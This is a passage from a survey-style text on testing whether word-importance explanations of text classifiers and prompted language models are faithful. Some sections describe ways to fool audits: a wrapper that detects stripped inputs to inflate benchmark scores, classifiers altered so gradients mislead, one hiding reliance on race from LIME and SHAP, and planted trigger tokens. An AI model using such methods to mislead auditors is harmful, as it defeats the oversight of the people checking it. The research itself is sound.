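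| Dataset | Comp., attention | Comp., gradient | Comp., LIME | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., gradient | Suff., LIME | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
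| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention agreed with human marks better than the gradient did on most of these datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset except Evidence Inference, and the best sufficiency on the same six. The test favours LIME, because LIME also scores words by removing them and observing how the output changes.

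On sufficiency, however, attention did better than the gradient on five of the seven datasets. On BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E, the gradient's top words preserved the prediction slightly less well than random words did. So even within one benchmark, whether gradients are more faithful than attention depends on the measure.

Atanasova and colleagues used a different deletion test. They masked the 10% of tokens ranked most important, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the classifier's performance at each step. If a method gives the highest ranks to the words the classifier relies on, performance drops early and the area under the performance curve is small, so lower scores are better.

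| Technique | BERT, pairs | BERT, films | BERT, tweets | CNN, pairs | CNN, films | CNN, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 | 51.78 | 59.69 | 64.72 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 | 56.16 | 59.09 | 65.78 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 | 54.32 | 59.86 | 61.17 |
| Gradient, L2 | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 | 34.16 | 49.04 | 35.67 |
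| Gradient times input, L2 | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 | 31.55 | 49.20 | 35.86 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 | 47.06 | 62.05 | 64.45 |

On sentence pairs and tweets, the L2 versions were much better than LIME, occlusion or Shapley sampling at finding the words that the classifiers needed. On film reviews, they did no better than random scores, and the other methods in the table did worse than random. The LSTM's gradients look better on film reviews, with a score of about 36, but the LSTM classified so poorly that its performance was already low before any masking.

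The film reviews show that word scores can agree with human judgement without being faithful to the model. BERT's gradient norms agreed with the words people marked more than twice as well as random scores did, but masking the words they ranked highest reduced BERT's performance no more than masking random words. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against using agreement with people to estimate faithfulness.

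Their results also conflict with ERASER's, as the agreement scores did. On e-SNLI, they found gradient norms far ahead of LIME, while DeYoung and colleagues found LIME far ahead of the gradient. The two teams used different classifiers and different deletion tests.

### How classifiers respond to stripped texts

Deletion tests feed the classifier texts such as "wonderful Spielberg", which are unlike anything in its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the extreme case of BERT trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every score depends on BERT's prediction for that token. BERT was never trained to classify it, so the prediction depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

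Hase and colleagues accept that removing the words caused the fall in a single trained classifier's confidence, whatever the reason, so they don't think the oddness of the remaining text is a sufficient objection. They object that the score can depend on the classifier's random starting weights, when people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from its data.

How a token is removed also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did.

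As a remedy, they add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden at random. The classifier then learns to treat incomplete texts, and its accuracy on ordinary ones falls by only 0.7 points on average. The table compares the scores, in percentage points, of an ordinary BERT and one trained this way on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI.

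| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

Anchors, a method that searches for a set of words that almost guarantees the same answer, had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary classifier but worse sufficiency on the retrained one, so the ranking of methods can change once the classifier has seen incomplete texts. Integrated gradients did worse than LIME on both measures and both kinds of classifier, on this dataset and the four others in the main comparison. Plain gradients did so badly that Hase and colleagues moved them to an appendix. But they had summed the entries of each gradient, so positive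 and negative values could cancel, instead of taking a norm.

Random search tries up to about a thousand random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score on the test, so it isn't really an explanation method. Yet it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On the ordinary SNLI classifier its sufficiency was negative, which means the classifier was more confident when given only the selected words than when given the whole text.

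Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already shown that such selections can be strange. They ranked words by gradient times input, removed the least important one, and repeated this for as long as the model gave the same answer. In one example, a model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla. When they cut the question down to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

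On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words and the second sentences of SNLI pairs to 1.5. When crowd workers answered from the shortened questions, their F1 score fell from 81 to 32. They found the remaining words about as meaningful as those left after random deletion. So a selection can have excellent sufficiency without containing anything a person would call a reason.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to assign low confidence to nonsense. In another example, a passage gave the practice venues of two American football teams, and the question was where the Broncos practised. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model still gave the right answer with the same confidence. The low score therefore apparently reflected how little the model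 relied on the word, even though it looked absurd to a human reader.

Training the models to be less certain about questions with words deleted increased the length of the shortest questions from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy. But in one sequence of deletions, a word went from most important to least important after a single minor word was removed, so importance scores for the full text may be a poor guide to which words matter in the shortened one.

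A test can avoid blanks by substituting something the model would normally produce. The tests in *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026), for example, use the outputs from a second prompt. Each replacement comes from real text, but the combination may be one that no real text would produce.

### Gaming the deletion tests

Because stripped texts are easy to recognise, a model can treat them differently from whole ones. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by building a wrapper around a BERT classifier. A second BERT model first classifies the input as a whole text, an explanation by itself, or a text with its explanation removed. The original classifier handles whole texts as usual. The wrapper outputs complete confidence in the class for an explanation by itself, and no confidence in it for a text without its explanation.

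The wrapper did not change the predictions for ordinary film reviews or the highlights, but it raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention, from 0.26 to 0.83 for integrated gradients and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above any real method's score without the wrapper.

No ordinary developer would build such a wrapper, but it shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how a model treats texts with words removed, which its behaviour on real texts does not determine. An unmodified classifier may also treat these texts in peculiar ways.

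Using a separate model to judge the explanations doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X trains a judge on randomly masked texts and checks whether the judge can recover the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues point out that an explanation could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The judge would learn this code, and the explanation would score well without identifying any evidence. They also doubt the value of retraining the classifier on masked texts, since this produces a different classifier from the one to be explained.

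### Planting words that decide the label

Bastings and colleagues took a different approach and arranged to know the right answer in advance. They used three datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole reviews, about ten times longer) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). For each one they did the following:

1. They invented tokens that appear nowhere in the data and chose a rule by which those tokens set the label.
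2. They copied some of the texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and gave each copy the label that the rule required, whatever the text said. This made the dataset 20% larger.
3. They trained one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. They tested both on texts that all contained the planted tokens.
5. They scored the words of those texts with each explanation method and checked whether the planted tokens came first.

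Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. Under the single-token rule, one invented token means "positive" and another means "negative". Under the token-in-context rule, these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present. Under the ordered-pair rule, both tokens appear and the first one determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier could not rely on a single token or on the presence of any invented token.

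The fourth step checks two classifiers. The one trained on the enlarged data must get almost everything right, which shows that it learned the rule. Its accuracy was at least 99.7% in all 18 combinations of dataset, rule and network. The one trained on the original data must do no better than guessing, which shows that the other words don't help, and its accuracy was 50%. The planted classifiers also did almost as well as before on the original test sets, losing at most 0.6 points on average.

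Precision at k is the share of the top k words that are planted tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the rule. Mean rank is how far down the list you have to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. Suppose the ordered pair is "zeb" and "quol", and a method ranks "zeb" first, "wonderful" second and "quol" fifth. Precision at 2 is then 0.5 and the rank is 5. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank equal to k.

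The table gives precision for one good configuration of each method.

| Network and method | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Toxicity, single | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
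| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
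| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was close to perfect. On every dataset, its mean rank was 1 for the single-token rules and 2 for the others. On IMDB's token-in-context rule, by contrast, one had to read down the ranking to about the 97th word with LIME, the 109th with integrated gradients and the 214th with gradient times input. Taking the plain mean of the gradient's entries instead of the norm gave BERT a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46.

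For the LSTM, the ranking of methods was nearly reversed. The gradient norm usually found one of the two tokens and missed the other, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME mostly did better. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because shortcut connections let information skip past its layers.

Gradient times input was perfect on every single-token rule with the LSTM, but its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35 when the rule needed context. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 for random scores. It may have given one of the rule's two tokens a strongly negative score, which would put that token near the bottom of the ranking.

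A method's settings affected its precision almost as much as the choice of method did. For BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine datasets, and using 1,000 points instead of 100 made no difference. Replacing the zeros with the mask token's embedding raised precision on SST2's single-token rule from 0.29 to 0.71. On Toxicity's single-token rule, using probabilities instead of logits lowered precision from 0.70 to 0.28. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of each text, and with 100 copies its precision on the same rule was only 0.67.

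These results help explain, but don't settle, the disagreement over the sentence in which BERT's gradient norm ranked "eastwood" highest while gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest. On SST2, both the gradient norm and LIME almost always found a single decisive token, which is a reason to take LIME's ranking seriously too. The two rankings may be compatible. LIME's scores have a sign, so the lowest score can belong to a word that counts strongly against the predicted class. A norm would rank the same word highest because the classifier is very sensitive to it. In either case, a developer checking whether the classifier relies on actors' names would want to know about "eastwood".

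The planted rules are simple and always hold, whereas a real classifier often weighs many weak clues. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one classifier for each combination. The experiment supports using gradient norms to look for a few decisive words in BERT, but it doesn't show that the norms correctly rank ten words of moderate importance.

Some evidence suggests that the result extends to shortcuts that nobody planted. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, computed gradient norms for 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, then grouped reviews with similar top words. In one group, the top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. Earlier researchers had found by hand that BERT classifiers rely on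 such ratings and largely ignore the rest of the review.

In this group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating. Grouping the reviews by BERT's summary vector produced no comparable group, and integrated gradients did poorly. But the group included only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. In most of the other half, the gradient norm had not ranked the digits highly. Either it missed them or BERT was using other words, and we can't tell which without knowing what words BERT used.

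### Mixed documents and grammatical agreement

An earlier test also avoided deletion. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, joined fragments of different documents and classified the mixture. If a classifier assigns a mixture of newsgroup posts to Middle East politics, the word ranked most important should come from a post on that subject. The fragments are real text, so the input is less odd than a two-word review. But the test is lenient, because any word in the right fragment counts as a success.

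Poerner and colleagues deliberately avoided human judgement. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in their newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier has probably learned to associate it with electronics. One method marked the name as important, but a human annotator did not. Comparing the method with the annotator would have penalised it for marking a word that the classifier probably relied on.

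Poerner and colleagues' other test uses grammar. A network reads "the link provided by the editor above" and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. If it correctly predicts a singular verb such as "encourages", the explanation method should rank the subject, "link", as the most important word. They recommend layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and a version of LIME that samples short runs of words. In their CNNs, relevance propagation is practically the same as gradient times input, so the recommendation does not reject gradients entirely.

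Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the grammar test to larger networks that they had trained to predict the next word. They replaced the final layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, so that the scores would not reflect other reasons for choosing a verb. To pass the test, the highest-scoring noun must be singular if the network predicts a singular verb and plural if it predicts a plural one, even when the prediction is wrong.

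The grammar test still assumes that the network uses nouns as a grammarian would. Poerner and colleagues present it as a replacement for human judgement, but Ding and Koehn classify it as a test of plausibility. They measure faithfulness with two other tests. In one, they swap nouns without changing the grammar, for example replacing "nun" with "woman", and check whether the scores stay the same. In the other, they train a smaller network to imitate the original and compare the scores of the two. The table gives the share of newspaper sentences that passed the grammar test, and the average correlations in the other tests when the network's answer was right.

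| Network and method | Grammar test | After swapping nouns | In a smaller copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| LSTM, smoothed | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Transformer, smoothed | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

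Smoothing improved all three results for the transformer. For the LSTM, it made the top nouns look much more sensible but the scores less consistent. Plain gradient times input did slightly worse than chance on the LSTM's grammar test, although it had been very good at finding planted tokens in an LSTM. Ding and Koehn tried gradient norms early on and found them much worse, whereas Bastings and colleagues found the opposite for BERT. A method that finds decisive words in a classifier may not find the subtler cues in a network that predicts words.

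The comparison with a smaller copy also has a weakness. The transformer has 16 layers and its copy has four, so they may reach the same answer in different ways. If they do, faithful explanations of the two should differ.

### Retrained and randomised classifiers

A fairer comparison keeps the architecture the same. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares pairs of classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and a lighter variant of each, using four datasets of film reviews, financial headlines and biographies. In one comparison, both classifiers had the same training, but their final layers started from different random values. This comparison includes only the texts for which they gave the same answer, which were the vast majority. In the other, the researchers replaced a trained classifier's final layers with random ones, which makes its answers arbitrary.

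For each pair, overlap was measured as the intersection over union of the two classifiers' top 25% of tokens. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.14.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

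An overlap of 0.56 means that two classifiers that agree on the answer share about 72% of their top tokens, so their explanations differ noticeably. This could be a fault of the methods, but the classifiers may also have learned to rely on different words, since texts often contain several that point to the same class.

The gradient norm's results are more worrying, because its top tokens changed no more when the researchers randomized the final layers than when they retrained the classifier. Much of what the norm measures apparently comes from the lower layers, which kept their trained weights. Wu and colleagues' eye-tracking results also suggest this, since gradients matched reading times fairly well even in a BERT that had not been trained to classify anything.

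SHAP changed far more, as it should, but part of the difference may arise because its scores are signed. Randomizing the final layers can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it. That would reverse a signed ranking such as SHAP's but leave the gradient norm unchanged, even if the classifier still responded to the same words. The norm's stability is therefore a good reason not to treat it as evidence for a class, but weaker evidence that it picks out the wrong words.

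The same paper includes a deletion test, which counts how many tokens must be replaced, starting with the highest-ranked, before the classifier's answer changes. For BERT on SST2, this took 61% of the tokens in random order, 50% with the gradient norm, 38% with integrated gradients and 22% with SHAP. All the methods also beat random order on the randomised classifier, which the paper counts as a failure. That seems too harsh, because a classifier with random final layers still bases its arbitrary answers on some words, and a faithful method should find them. But the result does mean that passing a deletion test is no evidence that the explanation reflects anything the classifier learned about the task.

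### Misleading gradients on purpose

So far the classifiers have been honest, apart from the wrapper. Someone could also alter a classifier so that its gradients mislead while its predictions stay the same. A one-line example shows why this is possible. Take a logit f(x) that depends on a single number, and add a small wave to it:

f(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Adding the wave 0.01 sin(1000x) to the logit changes it by at most 0.01, so the predictions stay practically the same. But the wave's slope is 10 cos(1000x), so the gradient can change by as much as 10. Changing the gradient without changing the predictions is easier with text, because a text classifier only receives the embeddings of real tokens. Its outputs at those points determine all its predictions, but they don't limit how steeply the logit can change around them.

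Wang and others demonstrated in 2020 that gradient explanations of language-processing models can be manipulated, as Hsia and colleagues note in their review of such attacks. Other researchers have also manipulated attention weights, and one team built a classifier whose reliance on a sensitive feature, such as a person's race, did not show up in LIME and SHAP explanations. That attack works like the benchmark wrapper, by detecting the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP send to the classifier.

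In the example above, the wave would distort integrated gradients less than a plain gradient. Because of completeness, it could alter the score by at most 0.02, provided the calculation uses enough points to follow the wave. An attacker who knew which method an auditor planned to use could still design a different attack. A company with a reason to hide how its classifier works therefore shouldn't be the only one to compute its explanations.

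### Can gradients show that attention is wrong?

Gradients have also served as the standard for judging attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving out each word. They took this as evidence that attention weights do not explain predictions.

A weak correlation with gradient scores counts against attention only if the gradient scores are right, and gradient methods often disagree with one another. The planted tokens show that such a comparison can mislead. On SST2's ordered-pair rule, BERT's gradient norm had a precision of 1.00 and gradient times input 0.31, so anyone who used gradient times input as the standard would have wrongly marked down the gradient norm. With the LSTM, the figures were 0.51 and 0.92, so gradient times input would have been the better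 standard. Bastings and colleagues point out that researchers have used human reasoning, gradients, changes in probability and simpler models as stand-ins for the truth, and have ended up recommending different methods.

Leaving out a word is a better standard than a gradient because it measures the word's effect directly, though it has the problems of all deletion tests. It can also miss words whose effects overlap. If a text contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either one alone may barely change the prediction, and attention that correctly gave weight to both would then correlate badly with the measured effects.

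However, the case against attention doesn't depend on these correlations. Serrano and Smith removed attention weights directly and found that removing the largest ones often didn't change the decision. The comprehensiveness scores of DeYoung and colleagues also count against attention, although most of their sufficiency scores do not. Planted tokens would avoid the argument over standards, but Bastings and colleagues did not test attention.

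## Prompted language models as classifiers

Almost every classifier discussed so far had one output per class and learned its task from labelled examples. A large language model can do the same job from written instructions alone. If it is given the Spielberg review and asked, for example, "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word", the next token it predicts is the classification. Gradient methods still work on such a model, but researchers have to decide what to differentiate. The importance scores also cover the whole prompt, including the instructions and some formatting tokens that readers never see.

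### The gradient of an answer token

A language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the probability of "positive" depends on the logits of "negative" and also of words such as "The", which could begin a longer answer. Suppose the three have probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A firmer instruction to answer in one word might reduce the probability of "The" to zero. The probability of "positive" would then rise to 0.86, although "positive" would still be six times as likely as "negative". The gradient of that probability would therefore attribute some of a positive classification to the instruction.

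The margin between the two answers avoids this problem:

margin = z_positive − z_negative = log p(positive) − log p(negative)

Here z is a logit and p a probability. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels out, so the margin is about 1.79 with or without "The". Adding the same quantity to every logit also leaves the margin unchanged, which answers Lerma and Lucas's main objection to using logits.

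An answer may also have several spellings or take more than one token. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four models whether patients had a HIGH or LOW risk of diabetes, and pooled the probabilities of the variants of each word before taking the margin. For longer answers, *ABLE* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

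S_c = Σ_j log p(token j of answer c | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

It then computes gradient times input for every answer to a multiple-choice question, so each word of the question has as many scores as there are answers. (The aim is to compare language models by their patterns of scores, not to explain one decision.)

Liu and colleagues also took the gradient of the margin at several layers and multiplied it by the vector at each position. In their example, from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, sensible words such as "diabetes" and "glucose" had high scores in the first layer, but so did "Hg", part of a unit of blood pressure. Different tokens scored high in a middle layer, and hardly any token had a visible score in the last layer.

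The blank map at the last layer is expected. The model computes its answer from the vector at the final position of the prompt, and after the last layer no other position can affect that vector. In a chat prompt, the final position normally belongs to a formatting token. Liu and colleagues kept such tokens in the computation but left them out of the maps, so the maps don't show the importance assigned to them.

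The instructions can also change the scores of the other words. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence saying that both kinds of error were equally serious, "148" and "diabetes" shifted from supporting HIGH towards supporting LOW. The maps alone don't show whether the model's use of those words changed to the same extent.

### Why formatting tokens score highly

Before a chat model receives a message, software adds a token that marks the start of the text and others that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These tokens have embeddings like any other, so every gradient method scores them too.

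In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation often put most of the weight on start-of-text and formatting tokens. The latest version of their study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral on three tasks: sentiment, signs of forced labour and claims about the climate. They computed scores with both methods for the first two tasks. For Mistral, formatting tokens had a share of 32%, compared with 2% in the human rationales.

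A large gradient on the first token may accurately reflect what the output is sensitive to, even though a person would call it a bad explanation. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when the head has little to contribute, the weight has to go where it does little harm. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful, especially when the text is long. If many heads depend on the first token in this way, changing its embedding could disturb the whole computation, and a large gradient there would be correct.

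The start-of-text token's score would still not explain the classification. The token is the same in every prompt, and in these models a position can only receive information from earlier ones. Its vector at each layer is therefore the same for every review and can't distinguish this review from a negative one. Gradient times input also implicitly compares the token's embedding with an embedding of zeros. The score may correctly estimate the effect of that change, but there is no reason to make it, since the model never has to process a prompt with a blank start-of-text token.

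Scores on formatting that comes after the review are harder to interpret. The marker that opens the model's turn is also the same every time, but the model may use that position to collect evidence from the review. Developers can change other formatting, such as line breaks. If replacing a line break with a colon flips the answer, a developer needs to know, and a high score on the line break would be a useful warning. Making replacements that keep the prompt's meaning and measuring how the margin changes would show which high scores reflect a real dependence and which come from an erratic gradient.

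### What happens when the special tokens are left out

The simplest remedy is to compute all the scores and then drop those of the special tokens. Suppose the gradient norms are 6 for the start marker, 2 for the marker that opens the model's turn, 1.2 for "wonderful" and 0.8 for "Spielberg". Neither of the top two tokens is from the review. Dropping these two raises "wonderful" from 12% of the total to 60% and improves agreement with people a lot.

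Dropping the markers and rescaling the other tokens' scores is fair when comparing them with human rationales, since the annotators never saw the markers. But the remaining words stay in the same order, so a method that ranks "from" above "wonderful" will still do so. Readers who see only the rescaled highlights also can't tell that the review's words received just 20% of the total importance in the example.

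Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, remove punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. This is reasonable for most texts, but BERT classifiers of film reviews have relied on ratings such as "3/10", and removing every slash would discard part of that evidence.

Integrated gradients offer a cleaner solution. If the baseline is the same prompt with only the review's tokens replaced, the instructions and markers score zero. The scores of the review's words then add up to the difference between the margins with and without the review, which is much closer to what people want to know.

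Choosing a baseline to replace the review is difficult. For BERT, the mask token worked much better than zeros at finding planted words, but most chat models have no such token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only to predict the next token never learns to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The language model in that paper is trained to fill in masked tokens at any position, so it learns to treat the mask token as missing information, and the paper uses that token as the baseline.

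### Asking the model for its reasons

A prompted model can also list the words that mattered, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test such self-explanations systematically, in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* They asked ChatGPT to classify sentences from film reviews and either score every word from −1 to 1 or name only the most important ones. ChatGPT gave the explanation before the answer in some runs and after it in others.

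Outsiders cannot access ChatGPT's gradients, so Huang and colleagues compared its self-explanations with occlusion and LIME. The self-explanations did about as well in tests of faithfulness but often highlighted different words. The tests were limited because ChatGPT's confidence scores were round figures such as 0.8 or 1.0, which were too coarse to show the effect of removing one word from a long sentence.

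Open models make it possible to compare self-explanations with gradients. In Brandl and Eberle's study, the self-explanations agreed with human annotations on English sentiment with a kappa mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which is respectable given how much annotators disagree with each other. On the climate claims, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.24. A model that lists the words people would choose for a film review therefore won't necessarily do so for a harder subject.

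Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that gradients matched human judgement more closely in many cases. They used sentence pairs from e-SNLI, claims from FEVER to fact-check, and 100 short biographies to sort into five medical professions. For each text, they requested as many words as people had marked, and they explained the correct label even where the model had chosen another. The table gives the token F1 before and after they fine-tuned the models on each task.

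| Model and task | Self-explanation, before | Self-explanation, after | Plain gradient, before | Plain gradient, after | Gradient times input, before | Gradient times input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pairs | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, claims | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
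| Llama 2 7B, pairs | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B, claims | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, claims | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

After fine-tuning, at least one of the gradient methods beat the self-explanation in seven of the nine rows. Random words would have scored 0.27 on the pairs, 0.34 on the claims and 0.22 on the biographies. Neither approach did well on the claims, where the self-explanations scored worse than random in every row. GPT-4 Turbo's self-explanations scored 0.53 on the pairs, 0.43 on the claims and 0.61 on the biographies, better than those of any open model before fine-tuning, but its gradients are not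 public.

Whether gradients or self-explanations did better depended largely on the task. Without fine-tuning, the open models classified pairs and claims at close to chance level, and gradients had the advantage there. The models classified the biographies well from the start, and on these self-explanations were ahead before fine-tuning and mostly stayed ahead after it. Language models also do well on sentiment, which may be why self-explanations look better in Brandl and Eberle's study.

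Fine-tuning also affected the two kinds of explanation differently. The agreement between gradient times input and people rose with the models' accuracy on the claims, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97. Self-explanations showed no consistent trend, and Llama 3's became much worse on the pairs. A gradient comes from the same computation as the answer, so it changes when that computation does. Listing important words is a separate task, which training a model to classify doesn't necessarily improve.

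Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. They tested two sizes of Gemma and Llama 3 on 200 snippets from film reviews and the titles of 200 food recalls, which the models had to sort by type of hazard. Gradient times input correlated with the human marks only on the recalls, while the models' own lists of important words correlated with them on both, to varying degrees. Randl and colleagues point to the texts as the reason, since a recall title has one or two decisive words, such as "salmonella", whereas the evidence in a review is spread out. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because the models were much better at the reviews (F1 of 0.89 to 0.95) than at the recalls (0.30 to 0.36).

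### Which explanation is more faithful

Brandl and Eberle found relevance propagation more faithful than gradient times input, which fits other evidence that ordinary gradients work poorly in transformers. But on the first few words, both were less faithful than the self-explanations. Fayyaz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they masked the chosen words and counted how many answers changed. They suspect that earlier results were inconclusive because the models classified so badly. A model that gives nearly every text the same answer will keep giving it whichever words are masked.

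Randl and colleagues had a version of this problem. The smaller Gemma model classified every fully masked recall as "biological", so masking could not change its answer for the 30% of recalls it had originally put in that class. Llama 3 usually replied that the text was missing, which counts as a change of answer but is little evidence about the masked words. In their tests, the self-explanations were at least as faithful as the gradient methods, and so were the words people marked. They conclude that self-explanations do well because the model imitates a person's choice of words, and people happen to choose words the model needs. If that is right, a self-explanation would miss a classifier's reliance on "Spielberg".

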